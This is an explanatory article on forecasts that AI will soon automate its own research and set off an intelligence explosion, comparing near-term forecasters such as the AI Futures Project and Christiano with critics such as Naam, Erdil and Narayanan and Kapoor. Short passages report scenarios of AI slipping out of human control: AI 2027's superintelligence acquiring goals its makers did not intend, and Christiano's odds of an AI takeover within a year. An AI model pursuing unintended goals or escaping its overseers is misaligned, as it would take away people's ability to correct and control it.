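# Forecasts that AI will soon reach a tipping point, and what critics make of them

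## Milestones, dates and probabilities: what the forecasts claim

An AI tipping point is the stage at which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, and progress speeds up as a result. The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. If each round of progress comes faster than the last, the result is an intelligence explosion. As of late 2026, several prominent forecasters expect the tipping point in 2027 or soon after. Others put it much later, or expect AI to take over much of its own research without an explosion. The two camps disagree about the evidence, but they also argue about different things, because a date such as 2027 may refer to any of several events. It may also be the year a forecaster considers most likely, the year by which they think the chance reaches 50%, or only a possibility worth preparing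 for.

### Good and Vinge

The idea is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

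Good's argument assumes a machine that beats people at everything, but it relies on only one of the machine's skills, designing machines. Today's forecasters have narrowed the question to when AI will be good enough at AI research, and they leave open how good it will be by then at other work, such as law or plumbing.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Good's estimate that somebody would more probably than not build the machine within the twentieth century. Vinge himself expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved at a steady rate for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005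 or after 2030."

Vinge's event was broader than Good's. Besides AI, it could come about through large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. In his essay, the runaway already depended on automating chip design, and Vinge wrote that it would never start if the brain computes far more than most people supposed. In that case, nobody would manage to automate the increasingly complex design work, so hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s.

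### Three claims that often travel together

Good got from a machine that designs machines to human intelligence left far behind in a couple of sentences, and Vinge's abstract has the human era ending shortly after that. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, takes this sequence apart into three claims:

1. Within a few years AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, and the feedback will speed up progress dramatically.
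2. This will quickly produce superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task.
3. Superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives, where electricity and the internet took decades.

A person may accept the first and reject the others. Automated research could speed up progress for a while, then run short of computing power for experiments or of easy-to-find ideas. Even forecasters who think a fast outcome is likely allow for this. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group whose members include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and forecaster Eli Lifland. Simulations in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) range from a jump to superintelligence within months of full research automation to rapid progress that stalls until more computing power arrives.

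Superintelligence could arrive without transforming society. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* points out that a system in a laboratory transforms nothing until people adopt it widely. Someone could therefore expect AI to run its own research by 2028 and, without contradiction, expect hospitals and building sites to change only as fast as they did with earlier technologies.

Williams leans toward the sceptics, but thinks their strongest arguments challenge the speed and scale of the change rather than its direction. On that reading, the two sides disagree about how far the change will go and whether it will take two years or several decades. This disagreement is narrower than their rhetoric suggests, but it matters a great deal to anyone who has to plan around it.

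The tipping point could be gradual. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) grants that recursive self-improvement has no fixed starting time, but thinks it useful to speak of a point after which nobody could doubt that it is under way, with people doing less and less of the research and progress continuing to speed up. The essay also lists different meanings of "timeline", a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone. They include the time until a system with given abilities exists, until AI has a given effect on the physical world, until human decisions can no longer change the course of events, and until everyone is dead.

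### The milestones

"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, is the usual name for AI that can do almost everything, but people define it in so many ways that the AI Futures Project now mostly uses narrower terms instead. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines these terms plainly, as does its November forecast, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) after new evidence of faster progress. The December 2025 model gives a stricter test for each term.

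| Milestone | Plain meaning | Test in the AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | AI for which a leading AI company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | With 5% of a present-day company's computing power and no human coders, it keeps the company's work going as fast as human coders without AI would |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI for which a company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI | With 1% of the computing power, it matches the research judgment of a staff whose every member is as good as the company's best; it also passes the Automated Coder test |
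| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Transformative AI | AI capable of changing society on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions | None |

In the model, the step from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher depends on research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. An Automated Coder lets a company carry out its experiments faster, but somebody still has to decide which ones should get the computing power.

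Transformative AI is the loosest of these terms. Convergence Analysis says it has arrived once AI has the capacity to transform society, whether or not anyone has adopted it. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report gave a median date of 2050, defined it as AI with an actual impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Someone who doubts that AI will be adopted quickly could give dates many years apart under the two definitions.

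The narrower terms change too. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used the milestone of a "superhuman coder", which required that a company be able to run, on 5% of its computing power, thirty times as many AI agents as it had human research engineers, each working thirty times as fast as its best engineer. The Automated Coder milestone that later replaced it has a weaker efficiency requirement, so a date forecast for one doesn't apply to the other.

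The wording of a question can shift a forecast by decades. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the fall of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

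An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two events ought to fall close together, but the forecast dates are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The people who answered about occupations had first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them think of the difficulties. Some may have pictured employers replacing their staff, although they were told to consider only feasibility.

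The form of the question also affected the answers. Researchers asked to name the year for a given probability put the 50% point for all tasks 17 years away, while those asked to name the probability for a given year put it 34 years away. The medians show that most researchers in the field expected very capable AI within the century, but they are too sensitive to phrasing to settle a dispute over 2027 versus 2032.

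### How to read a date

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Many readers took the title for a firm prediction. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 had been their modal year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later.

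The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. The two can differ. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 12% in 2028 and 9% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 49% over the decades after that. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%. This forecaster can truthfully name 2027 as the most likely year while believing there is a 70% chance that the event comes later.

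Forecasts of AI milestones are nearly always skewed toward later dates, because an event that has not happened yet can only be a little earlier than expected but can be much later. Statisticians call this a long right tail. In December 2025 Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The last date is more than fifty years after the midpoint, while the first is only five years before it. The tail reflects the ways the forecast could be badly wrong, such as a shortage of training data or an unnoticed mistake in the model.

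Confusing mode and median has led to errors in the press. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other papers whose writers compared the old modal year, 2027, with the date the new model gave when every input was set to its median. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's had moved back two to three years, to the end of 2030. The reporters measured this delay from the wrong starting point and, in several cases, attributed to Kokotajlo a date that came from Lifland's settings.

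Checking whether every detail came true is a poor way to score a scenario like AI 2027. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland explained that he and his co-authors had tried to write what seemed most likely at a high level, then filled in details that were each improbable. For example, they gave perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs in the story acquire. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) instead compared the scenario's overall pace with reality. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted speed, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

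Most of these forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe, no serious disruption of supply chains, and no slowdown imposed by governments or the companies themselves. Lifland, Halstead and their co-authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post they call such a slowdown incredibly urgent. If a slowdown happens and no such system arrives in 2027, the forecast will be untested, and critics may reasonably object that the condition makes it hard to prove wrong.

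Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert date of 2050 for AGI, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These figures apply only if AGI comes before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40% (half of 80%), and it passes 50% in the later 2050s. The milestone is also demanding, since most of the panel must agree that a commercially available system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A panelist could expect AGI by this definition in 2050 and still expect a company to automate its own research long before then.

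Once the dates have passed, readers can judge forecasters by their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 70% to each of a hundred events is well calibrated if about seventy of them occur. One event is little evidence unless the forecaster called it nearly certain or nearly impossible. The tipping point will happen at most once, so anyone judging its forecasters has to rely on their record on other questions, usually nearer ones. That record may not carry over to the tipping point. Convergence Analysis notes that superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-run questions, have no record on questions that take decades to resolve.

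A forecast without a stated probability is even harder to score. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* complains that Anthropic, the AI company, never made clear what probability it attached to that date, though phrases such as "we expect" suggest more than 50%. Vinge's "surprised" is similarly unclear. Good's "more probable than not" gives no exact figure either, but it does mean more than 50%.

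### Where the two sides part

Forecasters can agree about how fast AI will improve on tests and still disagree by many years about when it will reach the milestones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* attributes part of the difference between Lifland's dates and the later dates from the company Mechanize to a disagreement about how much benchmark scores show about progress toward human-level AI.

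Part of the dispute is over how much AI already speeds up AI research. Labor uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up researchers' own work, is larger than the gain in overall progress, so the answer depends on which is measured. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed in 2025 that a 50% rise in researchers' productivity might make algorithms improve only 15% faster, because experiments also need computing power.

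Another uncertainty is whether the loop of AI improving AI can sustain itself. Better AI researchers find more improvements, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and the speed of progress after full automation depends on which effect is stronger. It is also uncertain whether the gains would spread from AI research to the rest of the economy, where goals are often vague and nobody can check the result automatically.

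Platt's gibe about thirty years of thirty-year predictions was already fair in 1993, and doubters can still reasonably cite it. But Williams points to a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025.

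## The case that the tipping point is one to two years away

Forecasters who expect the tipping point in 2027 or 2028 divide the work of improving AI into jobs people at AI companies do today, and ask when AI will be able to do each one. They think AI has almost taken over the first job, writing code, and will take over the rest within a year or two.

### The feedback loop, step by step

1. AI writes the code for experiments and for training new models, and it finds and fixes its own mistakes. Researchers describe what they want and no longer program.
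2. AI designs the experiments. Given a question, such as whether a change in the training data helps, it works out a cheap test, runs it and interprets the result.
3. AI chooses which questions deserve the company's computing power. This is the research taste that separates an Automated Coder from a Superhuman AI Researcher.
4. The company runs many copies of the automated researcher day and night. It finds better training methods far sooner than its human staff could have, and uses them to train a better AI.
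5. The better AI is also a better researcher, so the next improvement takes less time than the last. The loop has closed, and its speed no longer depends on people.

The speed-up in the last two steps comes from a sudden increase in research labor. A company needs years to find and train good researchers. Once AI can do their job, the company can add researchers by running more copies of the AI, and every improvement to the AI improves all the copies. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe a loop that needs better software but no new chips, provided the returns to research effort don't fall too quickly. Even in such a loop, a company has to train a new model before it benefits from a better algorithm. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added this delay to their forecasting model in August,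 which made the fastest outcomes less likely.

Step 1 has the best evidence. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI systems finishing software projects that would take people months or years, with only a moderately sophisticated program to direct them. In one project, Claude wrote a compiler for the C programming language almost entirely on its own. A computer could easily check the results of these projects, for example by testing whether the compiler translated test programs correctly. There is no such test for deciding which of fifty research ideas deserves a month of a company's computing power, so success at step 1 is only indirect evidence about step 3.

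### How AI 2027 pictured the steps

*AI 2027* put these steps into a story with dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time, asking each time what would most likely happen next. They drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than a hundred people.

The story opens in 2025 with AI agents that impress in demonstrations but are unreliable in practice. Personal assistants make mistakes on errands, while less visible coding and research agents start to change how programmers and researchers work. The fictional company OpenBrain then builds the largest data centers in the world and trains a model, Agent-1, with about 200 times the computation used for GPT-4. OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind.

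In a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the AIs Agent-2 and Agent-3 take over most of OpenBrain's research and development in the first half of 2027. The best human researchers have stopped coding but still contribute research taste and planning. Many of their ideas are useless, though, because the AIs tested them weeks earlier and found them unpromising. By the middle of the year, research is moving ten times as fast as it would without AI. Later in the year, OpenBrain produces Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, and superintelligence follows by the end of 2027, with goals its makers did not intend. Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote an ending in which the companies and countries keep racing, and later added a more hopeful one in which they slow down.

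The dates came partly from a forecast of AI time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Lifland and Jurkovic extended the trend until it reached the level of a superhuman coder. They also guessed that the first such coder would have at least as much research taste as the median researcher at a leading company. If so, a company that had automated step 1 would already be some way into step 3, and only months might separate the two steps.

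Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expected automation to go more slowly than the scenario describes. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, he suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning that about four in five outcomes would be slower.

### The forecast of November 10, 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as in the story. In November METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in the story.

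They published their new forecast within days. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027, and they see a 35 to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at only 50%. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate from November 27, Kokotajlo went further and said he expected superintelligence in 2027.

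The group got its dates in several ways. The simplest method starts by estimating how good AI's research taste is now, then extends the recent rate of improvement in a straight line until AI reaches the level of a Superhuman AI Researcher. This gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. It assumes no further speed-up, which makes it cautious if the group is right about how the loop works. But research taste is hard to measure, and an error in the starting level would directly change the date.

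Another method extends the trend in labor uplift. The August update illustrates this with a simpler calculation about coding. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the calculation tracks the excess over 1. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, an excess of 1, and that the excess doubled every five months. He guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, an excess of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, which gave a date of May 2028.

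In November Lifland and colleagues applied the same reasoning to Anthropic employees' own estimates of their labor uplift, and got a date of mid-2028 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, the latest any of their methods produced. They think assuming steady exponential growth in uplift may be too cautious, because better AI should make it grow faster. They also warn that the employees may be overestimating their uplift. In August they had discounted a similar survey, in which Anthropic's staff put their coding speed-up at four times on average, and Kokotajlo used two.

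A constant bias in such surveys would shift the forecast without changing the estimated doubling time. If employees always report twice the true excess, the forecast moves by only one doubling, about five months on Kokotajlo's figures. A bias that grows as people become more enthusiastic would cause a larger error, because it would make the trend look steeper than it is.

Another method extends the trends in an Anthropic graph, which shows the share of its research and development tasks that AI handles at various levels of independence. This gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027. Like the other methods, it leaves out the extra speed that automation would bring. It also ignores how hard the remaining tasks are. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. A straight line through those two figures reaches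 100% in early 2028, but the last tasks may need the most judgment and could take far longer to automate than this projection implies.

The group also looked at how much uplift each additional point on a capabilities index brings. Such an index combines many benchmarks into one score, and lately each point seems to have raised uplift by a larger factor than the one before. If this factor keeps growing at its recent rate, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in December 2027. The date moves five months earlier, to July 2027, if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago and the whole speed-up has happened since. There are few data points for estimating how fast the factor is growing.

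In a toy model by Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper on software feedback, superintelligence arrives in about a year, which implies a Superhuman AI Researcher sometime in 2027. The model assumes that better software alone can keep the loop accelerating, so the result is not evidence for that assumption.

The most elaborate method uses the full AI Futures Model, which includes the feedback from automation. The group ran the model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs in which AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7 in November 2026. In the median of those runs, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in February 2027. That date is early partly because AI in these runs already has the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. When the group also required the multiplier to be only 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

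February 2027 is the least reliable of these dates. Before the filtering, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. The runs that survived are therefore few and unusual, and the group itself says the model was wrong and it could not establish why. If something outside the model caused the speed-up, filtering will keep whichever runs happen to match it, for reasons that may have nothing to do with what happened at Anthropic.

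The simple methods give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, but they are not fully independent because they share much of their evidence, namely METR's estimate, surveys of Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic's records of who does what. METR would not have been surprised by a true rate of progress anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. If the true rate is near the bottom of that range, several of these dates move later together.

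The AI Futures Project wrote in a December 2025 post that its overall forecast also includes its judgment of arguments that no model captures, such as whether today's AI lacks true originality or the ability to keep learning. Mowshowitz thinks the group was right to move its dates earlier. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He points out that when growth is exponential, a small error in the rate of acceleration can change the predicted date a lot.

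### Cotra's extrapolation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) infers from the doubled pace of progress how much faster the researchers must be working. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic.

AI capabilities depend on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. AI's help with research speeds up only the algorithms. Suppose algorithms and hardware used to contribute one unit of progress each per year. To double the total to four units while hardware still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms had already contributed two-thirds of progress, the factor would be 2.5. Cotra settles on a range of two to three, to allow for doubt about how large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI.

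The next step goes from algorithms to labor. Finding a better algorithm takes researchers' work and also computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, with both given equal weight:

research output = √(labor × experiment compute)

With the same computing power, doubling output requires four times the labor, and tripling it requires nine times. For that, AI would have to make researchers four to nine times as fast.

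Cotra then raises the figure, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Companies used to make up for this by hiring, but their human staff still grows at about the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold progress at its new pace. Cotra puts the uplift needed after several months of faster progress at perhaps ten, with a wide margin of error, while Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve.

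A tenfold uplift would usually speed up research more than hiring ten times as many people, because people have to divide and coordinate their work. Cotra compares the uplift to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days while one passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much however many people it hired.

Cotra's default expectation is that uplift will keep growing as AI improves. If the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. As a hypothetical example of how a modest speed-up could lead there, suppose progress now runs at twice its old speed, so a year's worth takes six months, and each further year's worth doubles the speed again. The next year's worth would take three months, the one after that six weeks, and so on. These intervals never add up to more than a year, so within twelve months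 AI would make more progress than it previously would have in decades.

No real process can keep halving its intervals like this, because experiments and training runs take time. Cotra calls the extrapolation "naive" and states its conclusion conditionally. Cotra argues that today's uplift must be large because easy ideas are running out, but that is also a reason to doubt that the speed-up will compound. The estimate of today's uplift is therefore better supported than the extrapolation, although it is subject to all the uncertainty in METR's measurement.

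### Christiano and Patel

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, formerly ran AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the chance of superintelligence within a year is about one in three if developers do not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). By superintelligence he meant AI so much better than people at almost everything that people would have little chance of competing with it or controlling it.

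His reason is the same feedback loop. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that automating AI development would rapidly increase the amount and quality of the labor that goes into it. He also argues that an AI trained entirely inside a data center could still be dangerous outside it, because it would be good at learning from real-world experience.

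Christiano's estimate of one in three means he thinks superintelligence will probably not arrive within the year. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, notes that Christiano carefully stresses the uncertainty. Christiano's figure is close to the lower end of the AI Futures Project's range for top-expert-dominating AI, although the milestones differ and his period ends slightly sooner. He puts the risk of AI taking over within the next year at closer to 10% than 1%. Even without a firm date, he wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, someone might steal the most powerful system from a company that stopped for safety reasons.

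Patel had been a prominent doubter. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade away". He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks AI will equal the best experts in every field by 2030, and finds 2027 plausible.

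A new employee becomes useful over months by absorbing feedback, remembering mistakes and learning how the workplace runs. Today's models largely lack this ability, called continual learning, and Patel argued for a year and a half that this kept them from replacing people. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he still holds that the lack of continual learning makes models less productive, and that AI is worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6, for example, can solve a famous open problem in mathematics but can't do his video editor's job. However, he no longer assumes that AI must learn like a person before it can speed up AI research.

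Progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems. Two years later, one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which a mathematics institute had offered a million dollars each. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the problem without that ability, and he thinks AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training recipe works, and the past fifteen years of AI progress have required little new theory.

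AI researchers can also measure many of their results quickly. They can check how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel suggests a more demanding test, which is how soon an AI trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Methods that raise one score often help with other tasks too. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it proved just as useful for generating text and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now use them in many other fields.

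Patel concludes that AI with a narrow skill in AI research could produce broad gains. He imagines it making as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. The automated researchers would not need to learn on the job as people do if they could find algorithms that let their successors do so.

Cindy Wu, who replied to the essay, objected that choosing a good measure is most of the work. Somebody has to turn a vague goal into a number that a model can't game, and supply the data and practice tasks behind it. Patel's answer on data draws on a study by Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. The study found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage at which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, than better designs did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering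 and better ways of generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This is a good answer for pre-training, but a weaker one for the later stages, where companies train models on practical tasks and someone has to decide what counts as good legal advice or a well-edited video.

### What has to be true

The case for 2027 or 2028 depends on five premises:

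- AI is already speeding up research at the leading companies by a large factor. If METR's estimate or the employees' reports are much too high, most of the November dates lose their starting point.
- The recent trends will continue or steepen for at least another year. Several of the methods extend a trend that has only a short history.
- AI that excels at tasks with clear goals and quick checks will also learn to choose research directions. Without this, companies get an Automated Coder and then wait for a Superhuman AI Researcher.
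- More research labor will keep producing more progress, although computing power grows more slowly and ideas get harder to find. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. A shortage that only matters at ten times the old speed might not be visible at twice the old speed.
- AI that is very good at AI research will soon be very good at other work. The feedback loop could start without this, but top-expert-dominating AI in 2027 could not. Nor could the future that MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, in which AI drives a century of technological progress in a few years.

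## The case for a later date or a slower change

Most critics of a 2027 date accept that AI already does much of the work at the leading AI companies, but they disagree with the forecasters about what happens next. Some expect progress to stay fast for years without accelerating itself in the way the near-term case requires. Others think offices, hospitals and governments will take decades to absorb whatever the laboratories produce. Still others have no rival forecast but think so large a claim needs better evidence than anyone has offered.

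### Fast progress without an early explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects it to advance faster than nearly any other technology has. But he thinks an explosion would not follow even if AI did all of its own research, because by his calculation the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as current data suggest just to sustain itself.

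His argument rests on diminishing returns. As the easy improvements run out, a company needs more research labor, chips and money every year to keep improving its models at the same rate. Even if AI makes researchers much more productive, that may only meet the growing need, and progress would continue at its old speed.

Naam also argued that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up, according to the economics writer Noah Smith's summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). That was in September, before METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. If correct, METR's estimate contradicts this part of Naam's argument, at least for Anthropic.

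The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith also describes, grant that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the one before. Using an economic model of recursive self-improvement, they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If they are right, progress can keep accelerating only while investors keep spending more on it, whereas the explosion Good imagined would not depend on growing investment.

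Naam says he could be wrong and points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He claims the evidence doesn't suggest an explosion "anytime soon" but gives no year or probability, so his claim will be hard to score.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of an explosion over the next three years at 10 to 20% in the November 27 debate with Kokotajlo that Patel hosted. Patel's summary gives around 20% before 2029 for an explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If an explosion would bring full automation, these figures leave a roughly 30% chance that full automation arrives between 2029 and 2040, and a 50% chance that it arrives later or never.

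Erdil said he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about what researchers call a software-only singularity. In this scenario, the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but each generation of AI uses them much more efficiently to improve the next. The loop runs for a long time before it fizzles out, and delivers perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil considers this possible but thinks there is too little evidence for high confidence.

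Kokotajlo, who puts the chance above 50%, expects weaknesses such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data to disappear quickly once AI research is fully automated, because the automated researchers would solve them. He may be right, but his argument assumes that automated research is already improving AI quickly by the time a shortage of data starts to slow progress.

Both men thought the gap between their probabilities was not huge. Erdil's 20% is odds of one to four, and 50% is even odds, so he would move to 50% after seeing evidence four times as likely in a world headed for an explosion as in one that isn't. A single surprising year could provide such evidence. METR's report evidently did not, since Erdil gave his figures three weeks after it came out.

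Erdil seems to have shortened his timeline considerably already, though the evidence is second-hand. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that Erdil, then at Epoch AI, thought transformative AI was 30 to 35 years or more from driving substantial economic growth. The person who posted it had not listened to the discussion and could not vouch for the summary's accuracy. Erdil's median for full automation, which sounds at least as demanding, is now 14 years away. His predictions for 2027 are optimistic and specific enough to check within a year or so. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

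Other critics are willing to suppose that AI will automate AI research, but doubt that general superintelligence would soon follow. Karthik Tadepalli, who had earlier written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, now thinks people have read too much into them (*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). METR studied how AI affects AI research at one company, so its report contains no evidence about the jump from a Superhuman AI Researcher to top-expert-dominating AI, which is the jump that people with long timelines usually dispute. They argue that obstacles outside the laboratory will slow AI down, such as the difficulty of collecting data on other kinds of work.

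Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible, but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm side. He also doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's speed-up. Even if he is wrong about that, his point about the jump is good. Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as the biggest reason for their new forecast. The report can support their date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, but their odds for top-expert-dominating AI also depend on their model, which assumes that broader abilities are one more milestone that follows from better AI research.

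Tom Reed (2026) makes a similar objection in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He thinks automating AI research isn't enough to bring about superintelligence in every domain soon afterwards, though he grants that full automation could plausibly lead to exponential growth in AI's overall capabilities. Forecasters usually infer that superintelligence would soon follow, and Reed notes that AI companies have made this inference their strategy as well as their prediction.

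### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy and society, but over decades. They start with the economy and reason back to AI research in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, twelve days after *AI 2027* came out.

They distinguish stages that people tend to treat as one. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* is the development of products that use those methods, and *adoption* is the decision by a person or organization to use the products. Each stage has its own speed limits. Faster AI research shortens only the first stage, so if most of the delay lies in the others, even a very large advance in research would take a long time to affect ordinary work. They compare this to electricity, which took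 decades to change how people live.

Many readers have misunderstood the word "normal". Electricity and the internet are also normal technologies in this sense. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the text of a July conference keynote, Narayanan (2026) compares AI's likely effect to that of the Industrial Revolution and says he and Kapoor are not AI sceptics. They expect AI to become transformative by Ajeya Cotra's definition, which requires an impact of that size. They disagree with the near-term forecasters about how long it will take and who will be in control.

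Their thesis doesn't depend on slow technical progress either. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who had adopted the thesis because they were disappointed by GPT-5, released that summer, may have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, the mathematical proofs of 2026 don't refute it. Evidence against the thesis would have to show fast change in firms and institutions.

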